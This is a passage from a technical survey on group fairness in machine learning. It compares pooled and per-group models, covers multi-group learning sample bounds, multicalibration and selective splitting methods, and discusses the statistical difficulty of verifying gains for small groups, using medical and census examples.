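$$(1-\lambda)(\ell_1+\ell_2)+\lambda\,|\ell_1-\ell_2| .$$

The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the gap between them, so the same loss can be written as

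$$2\lambda\max\{\ell_1,\ell_2\}+(1-2\lambda)(\ell_1+\ell_2).$$

If group 2 is worse off, this simplifies to $\ell_2+(1-2\lambda)\ell_1$. The better-off group's error therefore raises the joint loss when $\lambda$ is below 1/2, has no effect at 1/2, and lowers the loss above 1/2. The table gives the joint loss, in percentage points, for three possible models.

| Errors in groups 1 and 2 | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=0.5$ | $\lambda=0.75$ |
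|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 20% | 25 | 20 | 17.5 |
| 5% and 13% | 18 | **13** | 10.5 |
| 20% and 20% | 40 | 20 | **10** |

At $\lambda=0.75$, the model with the best score quadruples group 1's error and does not reduce group 2's. It scores better than a model that would have cut group 2's errors by a third without making anyone worse off.

Dwork and colleagues compare this to a teacher who plans a semester's curriculum to close the gap between two groups of students. If no curriculum can bring the weaker group up to the stronger group's level in that time, a teacher minimizing this loss with $\lambda$ above 1/2 would deliberately misteach the stronger group. They conclude that a gap can be a good measure of unfairness but a bad thing to optimize. They also acknowledge that someone whose primary requirement is equal error rates might accept the harm, and would rather hold a lottery than introduce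 any inequity.

Worst-group training corresponds to $\lambda=1/2$. Harming the better-off group never improves a model's score, but it doesn't worsen the score either until that group becomes the worst off, so the first and third models in the table score the same. A slightly smaller $\lambda$ breaks the tie. At $\lambda=0.45$ the scores are 20.5 and 22, so the developer would keep the model that is accurate for group 1.

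### Learning from several distributions

Worst-group training also has an advantage in theory, because it can need far less data than separate models. In multi-distribution learning, each group is a source from which the learner can request examples, and the learner decides how many to take from each. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao developed an efficient approach in 2022, and in 2024 Zhang and colleagues and Peng extended it to every hypothesis class of VC dimension $d$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of examples required is

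$$\frac{d+K}{\varepsilon^2}\quad\text{for one model,}\qquad\text{compared with}\qquad \frac{Kd}{\varepsilon^2}\quad\text{for } K \text{ separate models.}$$

With $d=50$, 40 groups and $\varepsilon=0.05$, training one model for all the groups takes 36,000 examples, and training separate models takes 800,000. For the single model, about $d/\varepsilon^2=20{,}000$ examples are enough to learn a model for a mixture of the groups, and $1/\varepsilon^2=400$ from each group, or 16,000 altogether, are enough to measure how well the model performs on that group. Separate models need 20,000 examples for each of the 40 groups.

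However, the 36,000 examples guarantee that the worst-off group's error is within 5 points of the lowest that a single model can achieve, while the 800,000 guarantee that every group's error is within 5 points of its own best model's. If half of the groups had opposite labels to the other half, as in Dwork and colleagues' example, no single linear model could get the worst-off group's error below 50%. The first guarantee would then allow an error of 55%, while separate models would err on at most 5% of each group.

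The saving also depends on being able to request data. A hospital with a fixed set of records can't get more from whichever group turns out to be hardest to classify. If only 30 of its records come from one group, the hospital can't even measure that group's error to within 5 percentage points.

### Matching the best model for overlapping groups

Multi-group learning allows groups to overlap, which creates a problem that separate models don't have. *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example, restated here in medical terms. Suppose a clinic sees equal numbers of younger women, older women and older men. Half of the younger women, two thirds of the older women and none of the older men have a disease. The hypothesis class contains only two rules, "always yes" and "always no".

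"Always yes" is the better rule for women, with an error of 42% against 58% for "always no", while "always no" is better for older patients, with an error of 33% against 67%. The two rules conflict for older women, who belong to both groups. But a predictor that combines the rules can do at least as well on each group as that group's best rule. If it predicts "yes" for all women and "no" for older men, it errs on 42% of women, the same as their best rule, and on only 17% of older patients, half the error of their best rule. This predictor is outside the hypothesis class, and multi-group learning generally has to use such predictors.

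Rothblum and Yona introduced the problem in 2021. Their analysis required the class to contain one model that is nearly the best for every group, and Deng and Hsu (2024), in *Multi-group Learning for Hierarchical Groups*, point out that this excludes cases where the groups' best models are very different. In 2022 Tosh and Hsu removed the requirement with a technique called sleeping experts. Each expert is a pair consisting of a group and a candidate model, and it is awake only for people in its group. The learner goes through the training records one at a time, averages the predictions of the awake experts, and shifts weight toward those that do well. With $|\mathcal{H}|$ candidate models, $|\mathcal{G}|$ groups and $n_g$ records from group $g$, the excess error in every group is at most of the order of

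$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\mathcal{H}|\,|\mathcal{G}|)}{n_g}} .$$

If a learner had to be accurate for only one group, the bound would be the same but without $|\mathcal{G}|$. With a million candidate models and the hospital's 89 overlapping groups, covering all the groups at once raises the bound by just 15%.

The computation is far less attractive. The hospital would have to track 89 million experts, and Deng and Hsu doubt that a practical version exists. The final predictor also picks among models at random, so the same patient could get different answers on different days. A cheaper version trains one model per group first and then learns how to combine them. Okoroafor (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, works this out for very large or infinite collections of groups, as long as each person belongs to only a limited number:

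1. Look through a sample of patients and keep the groups that occur often enough to matter.
2. Train one model on the records of each of these groups, and give all the models equal weight.
3. Go through a fresh set of records. For each patient, compute the average loss $\bar\ell$ of the models whose groups include that patient, then multiply the weight of each of those models by $1+\eta(\bar\ell-\ell)$, where $\ell$ is its own loss. Leave the other weights alone.
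4. For a new patient, pick one of the sets of weights from step 3 at random. Then pick one of the patient's groups with probability proportional to its weight, and use that group's model.

If two models with equal weights disagree about a patient and $\eta=0.1$, the correct model's weight grows by 5% and the other's shrinks by 5%. A 70-year-old Asian woman belongs to eight groups, including the group of all patients. If the model for Asian women over 65 had too few records to learn from, it would lose weight to the models for broader groups.

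This "one predictor" consists of 90 models and a rule for combining them, so it saves the hospital no training or storage compared with a separate model for each of 40 groups. It offers a principled way to choose among overlapping models, but the hospital must still know a patient's group at prediction time, as with separate models.

### A tree of models

Deng and Hsu avoid both the random choice and the enormous number of experts when the groups form a hierarchy, for example all patients, then women and men, then each sex divided by ethnicity, then by age. Their method, MGL-Tree, starts with the pooled model and works down the tree. At each group it trains a model on that group's records and compares it with the model inherited from the level above. The new model replaces the inherited one only if its error on the group's training records is lower by at least

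$$18\sqrt{\frac{2\log(|\mathcal{G}||\mathcal{H}|)+\log(8/\delta)}{n_g}} .$$

This rule produces a simple, deterministic predictor whose error is of the same order as that of sleeping experts. The margin is too large to use as printed. With a million candidate models, 53 groups in the tree and $\delta=0.05$, it exceeds 1 for every group with fewer than about 13,000 records, so those groups could never get their own model. A developer would have to choose a smaller margin by testing.

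Deng and Hsu tested MGL-Tree on 12 US census datasets, where the task was to predict income, employment or public health insurance. They grouped people by combinations of attributes such as race, sex and age. They compared MGL-Tree with a pooled model, a model trained only on the group being tested, and Prepend, an earlier method by Tosh and Hsu that arranges the groups' models in a list. MGL-Tree's error was consistently about equal to or lower than the error of the better of the pooled and group-specific models. In predicting employment in California, MGL-Tree did clearly better than both of these models, whether the model type was logistic regression, shallow decision trees or random forests.

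The improvements were largest for the simplest models and almost vanished for random forests and XGBoost on some datasets, as Wang and colleagues found for fully separate models. In the California income data, MGL-Tree used the pooled model or a broad racial group's model for many of the smallest groups. Prepend mostly used the small groups' own models and was less accurate for many groups, which Deng and Hsu attribute to overfitting. Deng and Hsu chose the census data partly because it has plenty of people in each intersection, so these are favorable conditions.

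### The October 2026 rate and what it means for small groups

In October 2026, Okoroafor settled how much data multi-group learning needs when the classes of groups and models may both be infinite. If $d_G$ and $d_H$ are their VC dimensions, about

$$\frac{d_G+d_H}{\varepsilon^2}$$

examples are enough, apart from logarithms, and under mild conditions no method can manage with fewer. Earlier methods that relied on an ordinary training procedure, rather than on a list of every group and model, needed about $1/\varepsilon^3$.

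The number of groups does not appear in this formula, and neither does the size of the smallest one. The reason is that $\varepsilon$ limits each group's excess error multiplied by the group's share of the population, $p_g$:

$$p_g\,\big(L_g(f)-\min_h L_g(h)\big)\le\varepsilon .$$

Some such weighting is unavoidable if the amount of data is to be independent of group size, because a group can be so rare that the training data contain none of its members. But it leaves small groups with very little protection. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, the guarantees are:

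| Group's share of patients | Largest excess error allowed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 points |
| 10% | 10 points |
| 2.5% (one of 40 equal groups) | 40 points |
| 1% or less | no limit |

With $d_H=50$ and $d_G=4$, even this would take about 540,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. The general algorithm also takes a lot of computation, because it calls the training procedure about $n^2$ times for $n$ examples, or roughly 290 billion times here.

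For groups that do not overlap, ordinary separate training already achieves the same rate. A group with share $p_k$ has about $p_k n$ examples, so its separate model has an excess error of about $\sqrt{d/(p_k n)}$. Multiplying by the group's share gives

$$p_k\sqrt{\frac{d}{p_k n}}=\sqrt{\frac{p_k\,d}{n}}\le\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

which is at most $\varepsilon$ once $n$ reaches $d/\varepsilon^2$. Logarithms aside, a more elaborate method has nothing left to gain.

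A hospital would probably prefer a guarantee that does not weaken for small groups. To bring the excess error below $\varepsilon$ in every group with a share of at least $\gamma$, separate models for disjoint groups need about $d/(\gamma\varepsilon^2)$ examples. For 40 equal groups, with $d=50$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, this gives the 800,000 examples calculated earlier. Okoroafor's method of combining group models needs about $(d_H+\log k)/(\gamma\varepsilon^2)$ if nobody belongs to more than $k$ groups. With $k=8$, this comes to 833,000. The hospital could therefore add all the broader groups, such as women and patients over 65, with about 4% more data, but the method does not reduce the amount of data needed for the small groups.

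Separate models for the 40 smallest groups might be less accurate for those broader groups than a single model would be. Predictions for women would come from 20 models, each trained on about a twentieth of the women's records, and Deng and Hsu's bound for women as a whole would be $\sqrt{20}\approx4.5$ times as large as for one model trained on all of them. Sun, Chzhen and colleagues (2026) prove in *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* that this loss of accuracy can happen. In their example, the same rule is best for everyone, and training on each small region separately inflates the error in proportion to $\sqrt{|\mathcal{G}|}$, whereas sleeping experts inflate it only in proportion to $\sqrt{\log|\mathcal{G}|}$. If the 20 groups of women did need different rules, however, the separate models might beat the best single model for women.

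### Why more groups must cost something

Sun and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid the factor of $\sqrt{\log|\mathcal{G}|}$ in general. Imagine patients with many yes-or-no features, each as random as a coin toss, and two groups for every feature: those who have it and those who do not. One feature slightly changes the risk of disease, and the rest are irrelevant. The more features there are, the more likely it is that an irrelevant one will look important by chance. Sun and colleagues show that for any method there is a version of this problem in which, with probability at least 1/4, some group's excess error is at least

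$$\frac{1}{64}\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|\mathcal{G}|)}{n\,p_g}} .$$

Going from 40 groups to 200 raises this minimum by 17%. The minimum itself is very small in absolute terms, about 0.03 percentage points with 40 groups and 20,000 records, so the proof shows that the penalty exists but gives little indication of its size in practice.

Okoroafor's lower bound comes from a situation like Dwork and colleagues' opposite labels. One rule is right for the members of some group and its reverse is right for everyone else, but the learner does not know which group it is. The learner therefore has to find the group from data, which is harder when the collection of possible groups is more complex. If the hypothesis class contained only one model, the learner could use that model, and extra groups would not make learning harder.

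The achievable error rate also depends on when an auditor picks the group to check. *A One-Inclusion Graph Approach to Multi-Group Learning* (Bergam, Deng and Hsu, 2026) studies the favorable case in which every group has a rule that makes no errors. If the auditor picks one group before seeing the training data, the paper's method achieves the best possible rate for a single group, of order $d/n$. If the guarantee must hold for all groups at once, including one picked afterward because its error looks high, an extra factor of $\log n$ is sometimes unavoidable.

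Overlap between groups can increase error much more under a stricter standard. In leave-one-out learning, the learner sees $n$ cases and all but one of their labels, and has to predict the missing label. The cases need not be a random sample. Bergam, Deng and Hsu (2026), in *The price of multi-group transductive learning*, compare the error in each group with what a learner could achieve by attending to that group alone. The two are equal for any number of disjoint groups, but with $K$ overlapping groups the error in some group can be $(K-1)/2$ times as large, or 19.5 times for 40 groups. If the data are randomly sampled and a perfect rule exists for every group, this factor is at most of the order of $\log^2 n$. A hospital whose records resemble a random sample of its future patients therefore has little reason to worry about overlap itself.

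Ardeshir and colleagues show that if every group has a perfect rule, the number of examples needed grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. At $\varepsilon=0.05$, that means 20 instead of 400 before other factors. Their direct method finds one classifier that fits all the training data and agrees with some rule from the class on each group. Finding such a classifier is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case, so they suggest training a model per group and combining them. Sun and colleagues obtain the faster rate under weaker conditions. For example, it holds for a group if the class contains the best possible classifier for that group and nobody's risk is close to 50%. Users do not have to specify in advance which groups qualify, and the other groups keep the slower rate.

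### Multicalibration

A developer who already has a pooled model can correct its probabilities instead of training anything new. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed multicalibration in 2018. It requires that among the members of any listed group who receive a predicted risk of about $v$, a share of about $v$ really have the outcome. The groups may overlap. The correction repeats one step:

1. Sort patients into cells by group and predicted risk, for example Black patients with a predicted risk between 25% and 30%.
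2. Find a cell where the average prediction differs from the observed rate by more than a chosen tolerance.
3. Shift all predictions in that cell by the difference, and start again.

In the kidney disease study described earlier, almost 36% of Black patients with a predicted risk of about 28% had the outcome, so the correction would add about 8 percentage points to their predictions. Shifting the predictions in a cell by their average error $s$ lowers the mean squared error there by $s^2$. If the cell contains a share $m$ of all patients, the overall mean squared error falls by $ms^2$, and since it can't fall below zero, the process must end. When groups overlap, correcting one can disturb an earlier correction to another, but each correction still lowers the overall error.

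A model can be calibrated without being informative. If 17% of a group develop kidney injury, a model that predicts 17% for every member is perfectly calibrated for that group but useless for deciding whom to treat. Multicalibration over only the groups therefore does not guarantee that the model performs nearly as well as the best model for each group.

Thin data limit this method too. With 20,000 records, 40 groups and ten risk bands, an average cell has 50 patients. If the true rate in such a cell is 20%, the observed rate would typically be off by about 6 points, almost as much as the correction in the kidney example. Okoroafor notes that multicalibration can also need more data than multi-group learning. In some settings, methods that rely on an ordinary training procedure need $1/\varepsilon$ times as many examples as methods with unlimited computation, or 20 times as many at $\varepsilon=0.05$.

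The correction is often unnecessary. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When Is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, found that models with good overall calibration tended to be fairly well calibrated for each group. Multicalibration helped initially poorly calibrated models and large image and language models, though ordinary calibration sometimes achieved much of the same improvement. A hospital could therefore try a single adjustment for all patients first, then correct individual groups only where a clear error remains on records not used for the adjustment.

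## Deciding which groups get their own model

A hospital can train one pooled model for everybody and a separate model for each group, compare them group by group, and use a separate model only where it does better. In principle this selective splitting leaves no group worse off, because any group that would lose from splitting keeps the pooled model. But the hospital must identify those groups from the same limited records that make separate models risky.

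### What each group should be able to expect

*Fairness without Harm* (Ustun, Liu and Parkes, 2019) sets two conditions for a collection of models. Let $R_k(h)$ be the error rate of model $h$ on new cases from group $k$, let $h_0$ be the group-blind pooled model, and let $h_k$ be the model that group $k$ receives.

- Rationality: $R_k(h_k)\le R_k(h_0)$ for every group $k$. This is the no-harm condition.
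- Envy-freeness: $R_k(h_k)\le R_k(h_j)$ for every pair of groups $k$ and $j$.

Suppose patients could choose which group to report. If rationality failed, the members of some group would get better predictions on average by not stating their group, and if envy-freeness failed, by claiming to belong to another one. Even when both conditions hold, an individual patient may still get a worse prediction, since the conditions cover only averages.

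Neither condition requires equal error rates. If one group's error rate falls from 5% to 2% and another's falls from 20% to 19%, both groups gain, but the gap between them widens. Ustun and colleagues accept a wider gap in medicine, where the guiding principles are to do the best for each patient and to do no harm. They consider equal treatment or equal performance a more suitable goal in hiring and sentencing.

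A model for all women could meet both conditions for women as a whole while harming older women. Ustun and colleagues therefore check the conditions for the smallest intersectional groups, even when several of these groups share a model.

### A tree that chooses which attributes to split on

Their procedure first grows a tree of groups and then prunes it:

1. Start with the pooled model for everybody.
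2. For each group in the current division, try every attribute that has not yet divided it, and train one model per value of that attribute. Skip any split that would leave a group with too little data, for example fewer examples than features.
3. Make the split with the lowest estimated risk of breaking either condition. Save the resulting tree and return to step 2 until no split is possible.
4. Test every saved tree on held-out data, and discard it if any of the smallest groups does significantly worse than it would with the pooled model or another group's model.
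5. From the remaining trees, choose the one with the lowest cost, such as the error rate of the worst-off group.

The result might separate women from men and then divide only the men by age, which gives three models for four groups.

The risk estimate in step 3 sums $4e^{-n_k\hat\Delta^2/2}$ over all comparisons, where $\hat\Delta$ is the advantage of a group's own model on the training data. With a 10-point advantage, this term is practically zero for a group of 5,000 and 0.33 for a group of 500. For a group of 100 it is 2.4, which cannot be a probability, so for small groups the estimate is useful only for ranking the possible splits.

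Step 4 uses McNemar's test, which compares two models using only the people for whom exactly one of them is right. Suppose a group has 16 such people and the pooled model is right for 12 of them. If the models were equally accurate, the chance of the pooled model being right for at least 12 would be 3.8%, the same as the chance of getting at least 12 heads in 16 coin tosses.

The default assumption in the test is that a group's own model is better, which is hard to overturn with data from a small group, particularly after the correction for multiple tests. With 40 groups there are 1,600 comparisons, so an overall significance level of 10% requires a p-value below 0.00625% in each one. Getting 13 heads in 13 coin tosses is more likely than that. A group would therefore always pass if the two models disagreed on 13 or fewer of its held-out cases, even if the pooled model were right every time.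 Ustun and colleagues mention the opposite approach, which keeps the pooled model unless there is enough evidence for splitting.

Ustun and colleagues recommend training linear classifiers to minimize the number of mistakes directly, rather than a smoother substitute such as the loss in logistic regression. Each group's model then makes the fewest training mistakes of any model in the class, so both conditions hold on the training data. This requires integer programming, but they often found the exact optimum within minutes.

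The procedure was tested on five datasets. The table compares it with training a separate logistic regression for every group. A violation is a statistically significant failure of either condition on the test data.

| Dataset | Groups | Models in the chosen tree | Largest gain for any group | Violations, tree | Violations, one model per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 12 | 9 | 10.0 points | 0 | 1 |
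| Sleep apnea | 6 | 2 | 30.8 points | 0 | 0 |
| Rearrest | 6 | 2 | 2.2 points | 0 | 3 |
| Lung cancer | 4 | 4 | 2.8 points | 0 | 1 |
| Violent reoffending | 6 | 6 | 14.4 points | 0 | 0 |

The tree procedure may not fully explain these results. When Ustun and colleagues combined it with logistic regression, it produced five violations in total, the same number as training one model per group. Minimizing mistakes directly seems to have mattered at least as much as the choice of groups. Where the count was zero, the test may also have missed violations.

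The 30.8-point gain calls for particular caution. Ustun and colleagues balanced the labels within groups beforehand, which may have involved copying records. Their sleep apnea data have 3,016 records, while a later study by Ustun and others used 1,152. If copies of one patient's record were in both the training and test sets, the gains would look larger than they are.

### How often some group ends up worse off

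The later study, *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022), applies the same two conditions to any model that uses group attributes, including coupled models. Checking them requires training only one more model, which leaves out the attributes. The developer tests rationality by comparing the two models' errors in each group, and envy-freeness by changing the recorded group in the held-out data and seeing whether the existing model's predictions improve.

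An artificial example in the paper shows how a coupled model can fail the check. Suppose that 24 young women and 27 older men are healthy, 25 young men and 25 older women are ill, and no other features are useful. A group-blind model predicts "healthy" for everyone and makes 50 errors. A linear model with one adjustment for sex and one for age does best by predicting "ill" for everyone except older men. It makes only 24 errors, but all of them are on young women, for whom the group-blind model made none.

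Suriyakumar and colleagues then examined six clinical datasets. They report that a coupled logistic regression significantly violated one of the conditions for at least one group in four datasets when measured by error rate, and in five when measured by AUC or calibration error. These counts may not be exact, because the paper's detailed results list error-rate violations in five datasets, not four. For sleep apnea, they also show six groups with gains and four with losses, although there are only six groups.

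They also trained a separate logistic regression for each group. The table shows the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a model without group attributes.

| Dataset | Records | Groups | Overall | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep apnea | 1,152 | 6 | +7.0 | +21.7 | −7.8 |
| Cardiac, eICU | 1,341 | 4 | −0.9 | +13.0 | −8.6 |
| Cardiac, MIMIC | 5,289 | 4 | +2.2 | +7.9 | 0.0 |
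| Heart disease | 181 | 4 | +2.6 | +10.6 | −8.4 |
| Mortality | 25,366 | 6 | +3.2 | +20.8 | −0.6 |
| SAPS (age and HIV status) | 7,797 | 4 | +0.4 | +3.5 | −23.3 |

Separate models improved overall accuracy in five of the six datasets, but in four datasets at least one group lost more than seven points. A developer who looked only at the overall figures would have missed these losses. Some of them may be due to chance, because only a fifth of each dataset was held out for testing. The heart disease test set had about 36 people, or nine per group, so one extra mistake in a group would lower its accuracy by about 11 points.

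The best way to use group attributes depended on the dataset and the type of model. For logistic regression, one adjustment per intersectional group worked best in the eICU data, and separate models worked best in the mortality data. For neural networks, the results were reversed.

In a case study, Suriyakumar and colleagues predicted deaths among 2,066 intensive care patients with acute kidney injury, grouped by sex and race. Adding sex and race to a logistic regression lowered overall error by 1.4 percentage points, to 27.1%, but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men and by 1.9 points for men who were neither Black nor white. Error for the latter group would have fallen by 5.6 points if its members had reported a different race.

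The simplest remedy was to give both groups the model without sex and race. Separate models appeared to do better still, reducing error by 15.6 points for one group and 1.3 for the other. But Suriyakumar and colleagues seem to have used the same test data to choose each group's best model and to measure the gains, which tends to exaggerate the gains. They also suggest that developers stop asking patients for sensitive facts, such as HIV status, when these do not demonstrably improve predictions.

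### FairSDE's integer program

Tan and colleagues apply selective splitting to images. Their method, FairSDE, first trains a shared network to keep the groups' representations apart. The network learns a central point for every combination of group and diagnosis, and training pulls each image's representation toward its own center and away from the others. Each group's expert is a small classifier trained on that group's representations.

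FairSDE then compares every expert with an ordinary pooled network on validation data, which neither has seen. Let $e_k$ be the expert's accuracy in group $k$, $b_k$ the pooled network's accuracy and $s_k$ the group's share of the population. A variable $v_k$ is 1 if the group gets its expert and 0 if it keeps the pooled network, so the group's accuracy is

$$\alpha_k=v_k e_k+(1-v_k)\,b_k .$$

The integer program chooses the values of $v_k$ that solve

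$$\min\;\Delta-\lambda\sum_k s_k\alpha_k\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \alpha_k\ge b_k,\quad \Delta\ge\alpha_i-\alpha_j\quad\text{for all groups } i,j,k .$$

Here $\Delta$ is the largest gap in accuracy between groups, and $\lambda$ is the weight on overall accuracy. The condition $\alpha_k\ge b_k$ rules out harm. A solution always exists because every group can keep the pooled network.

A group can still be denied a more accurate model. Suppose that the pooled network is right for 80% of one group and 84% of another, equally large group, and that their experts are right for 82% and 88%. Using both experts produces a gap of six points. Using only the first group's expert produces a gap of two, so the program selects this option unless $\lambda$ is above 2. The second group then keeps the pooled network, although its own expert is four points more accurate. Something similar happened in Tan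 and colleagues' glaucoma experiment, where the better-served sex had an average AUC of 82.9% under the integer program and 83.5% when each group got whichever model had done better in validation.

Tan and colleagues used three medical datasets (skin lesions, chest X-rays and glaucoma images) and two face datasets (CelebA and UTKFace). The table gives the AUC of the worst-off group in the medical data, averaged over three runs. The group-specific output layers sit on top of the ordinary pooled network.

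| Dataset and grouping | Pooled | Own output layers | FairSDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, sex | 82.8% | 82.2% | 83.5% |
| Skin lesions, age | 75.1% | 73.7% | 76.0% |
| Chest X-rays, sex | 81.5% | 81.6% | 81.9% |
| Chest X-rays, race | 81.7% | 81.9% | 82.2% |
| Glaucoma, sex | 80.5% | 84.2% | 81.2% |
| Glaucoma, race | 78.1% | 80.4% | 78.6% |

FairSDE outperformed the pooled network in every row, by 0.4 to 0.9 points, and in all four tests on faces, by 0.5 to 3.0 points of accuracy. It was the only method compared that never reduced overall performance. But ordinary output layers did much better on the glaucoma data, where the groups were about equally large. A developer could include both kinds of expert in the selection step, since it works with any set of candidate models.

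### Groups learned from the data

Recorded attributes may not mark the divisions that matter most for prediction. The method of Cai and colleagues learns the groups and their models together, without using recorded attributes. A small neural network assigns each person to one of $K$ groups on the basis of the other features, and each group has its own logistic regression. Training tries to maximize

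$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big\{\big[R_k(h_0)-R_k(h_k)\big]+\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}\big[R_k(h_j)-R_k(h_k)\big]\Big\},$$

which is how much better each group does with its own model than with the pooled model, plus how much better it does than with the groups' models on average. In practice the procedure optimizes a smooth approximation, and a penalty on unequal group sizes stops it from putting nearly everybody in the same group.

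With two groups, the method had these accuracies:

| Dataset | Pooled | Split by recorded attribute | Learned groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income (race) | 81.3% | 80.7% | 83.4% |
| Violent reoffending (race) | 81.4% | 79.9% | 81.9% |
| German credit (sex) | 70.7% | 65.9% | 74.2% |
| Bank marketing (age) | 88.9% | 88.8% | 90.2% |

Splitting by the recorded attribute was less accurate than pooling in all four datasets. The loss was largest in the credit data, which has only 1,000 people. (For violent reoffending with learned groups, the paper elsewhere gives 83.2%.)

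The system assigns people to groups using only features other than the sensitive attribute, so as a whole it is a group-blind model, and a more flexible one than the pooled logistic regression. These results therefore do not show that separate models made the difference, since an ordinary neural network of similar size might do equally well. Like any group-blind model, the system would fail in Dwork and colleagues' example with opposite labels.

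Cai and colleagues also report the share of people whose assigned model predicted at least as well for them as any other model would have. With two groups, this share was between 87% and 98%. But it would be 100% if all the models were identical, so a high share does not prove that splitting helped.

The no-harm condition applies to the learned groups, not to demographic ones. Suppose a learned group of 1,000 people includes 50 older women, and the group's own model reduces its total errors from 200 to 150 but increases errors among those women from 10 to 20. The learned group satisfies the condition even though the older women do worse. A hospital would still have to record age and sex to audit how the model affects older women.

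Sensitive attributes can also be used to find the groups without being inputs to the groups' models. *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this to predict numbers rather than categories. In its neural network, the attributes determine how much weight each group's model gets, so they still affect the prediction. A law against any use of race would probably prohibit that. The paper's linear version can avoid the problem by averaging the groups' models into a single rule for everyone, but then no group has its own model.

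### Minimum-size rules in software

Many developers will rely on simple rules instead of a formal selection procedure. Microsoft's DecoupledClass, a tool based on Dwork and colleagues' method, checks every group before training. According to the Responsible AI Toolbox tutorial *Decoupled Classifiers*, the tool treats a group as invalid if it has too few people, if it makes up too small a share of the data, or if the rarer label makes up too small a share of the group's examples. The developer sets all three limits.

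By default, the software merges an invalid group with the smallest other group and repeats this until every group is valid. In one example with 286 breast cancer patients, it combined eight small groups, defined by age and menopausal status, into one group of 91 patients ranging from their twenties to their seventies. These patients share a model because their original groups were small, whether or not their medical needs are similar.

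The software can instead add data from other groups, at a reduced weight $\theta$, when training a small group's model. It takes this data only from groups with a similar mix of labels, and it still trains the models for large enough groups only on their own data. This option is not available if any group has too few examples of the rarer label.

The census example in Responsible AI Toolbox's *Decoupled Classifiers Case Study 2* divides people by race and predicts whether they have a high income. The software did not use borrowing because of one group of 271 people, 25 of whom had high incomes. The group was large enough, but high earners made up only 9.2% of it. The developer had set a minimum of 10%, which the group would have met with three more high earners.

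A percentage limit doesn't account for the number of rare cases in a group. The same limit excluded a group of 3,446 unmarried people with 218 high earners (6.3%) but allowed a group of 311 Native Americans with only 36 (11.6%).

To get around the refusal, the tutorial rebalances the data, raising the number of high earners in the group of 271 from 25 to 123. The software then accepts the group, although the added examples contain no information from new people. With $\theta=0.8$, the group's test AUC was 0.97, compared with 0.91 for a separate model. But the weighted data from other groups outnumbered the group's own by about 70 to 1, so its model was almost a pooled model. The tutorial does not include a pooled model for comparison.

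### Can a small group's test results be trusted?

Suppose that a model correctly identifies 20 of the 25 high earners in that group, a true positive rate of 80%. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{25}}=0.08,$$

so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 96%. This assumes that all 25 are available for testing. If the developer holds out a fifth of the data, only five are, and the standard error is 18 points.

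Comparing two models on the same people is more precise than measuring each one separately, but it still requires many people. Suppose the hospital with 20,000 records and 40 equal groups holds out 100 of the 500 records in each group. If exactly one of the two models is right for 10% of patients, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 3.2 points. The hospital would need about 1,550 held-out patients from a group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of two points at the 5% level.

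It would also run 40 tests. If no group benefits from its own model, tests at the 5% level will produce two false gains on average, and there is an 87% chance of at least one. A correction that keeps the chance of any false gain below 5% raises the number of held-out patients needed per group from about 1,550 to about 3,700.

A hospital could skip significance tests and give each group whichever model scores higher, its own or the pooled one. This does no harm when the two are equally good, but it makes separate models look useful even when they are not. If the difference in accuracy has a standard error of 3.2 points and there are no real differences, the chosen models would appear about 1.3 points more accurate than the pooled model on average. Measuring the true gain requires a further set of records that was not used to choose the models.

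In their glaucoma experiments, Tan and colleagues chose between an expert and the pooled network six times, for two groups in three runs, picking whichever did better on validation data. Two of the six choices were wrong on the test data. In one, they chose an expert with an AUC of 83.66% when the pooled network had 83.80%. In the other, they kept the pooled network at 79.98% when the expert had 80.38%. Both mistakes were small, as expected when two models are hard to tell apart. Tan and colleagues assume that validation and test cases come from similar populations, so a change in the hospital's patients could lead to larger mistakes.

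### When nobody can verify that every group benefits

Guaranteeing a benefit to every group is harder than finding one group that benefits. Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues (2022), in *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction*, ask how reliably any test can distinguish two situations: at least one group is worse off with a model that uses group attributes, or every group gains at least $\varepsilon$ in accuracy. For $K$ groups with $m$ test records each, they prove that in the least favorable case the error is at least

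$$1-\frac{1}{\sqrt K}\,(1+4\varepsilon^2)^{m/2}.$$

The formula must bound the sum of the two error rates, the chance of wrongly approving the model plus the chance of wrongly rejecting it. The paper defines the error as the average of the two rates, but a test that always approves the model has an average error of only 50%, and the formula can give values close to 100%.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues call a test unreliable if the bound exceeds one half. For small $\varepsilon$, staying below that level requires roughly

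$$m\ge\frac{\ln(K/4)}{4\varepsilon^2}$$

records per group. The requirement per group grows slowly with the number of groups, but every additional yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups that must meet it. With 50,000 records and a gain of one percentage point, a dataset can support at most three such attributes, or eight groups. With a record for each of the world's eight billion people, it can support 18 attributes but not 19.

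The hospital would need at least 230,000 test records in total to verify a one-point gain in each of its 40 groups. With 100 held-out records per group, it could not reliably verify gains below about 7.6 points. Even these numbers of records might not be enough for a reliable test.

Gains can be easier to estimate from real data than in the worst case, particularly when the two models agree about most patients. In an experiment based on census data, Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the smallest gain for any group more precisely than their worst-case theory would suggest. However, *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (2025) concludes that in many practical settings, especially classification, the data do not meet the conditions for validating such gains, even when the measured gains are positive.

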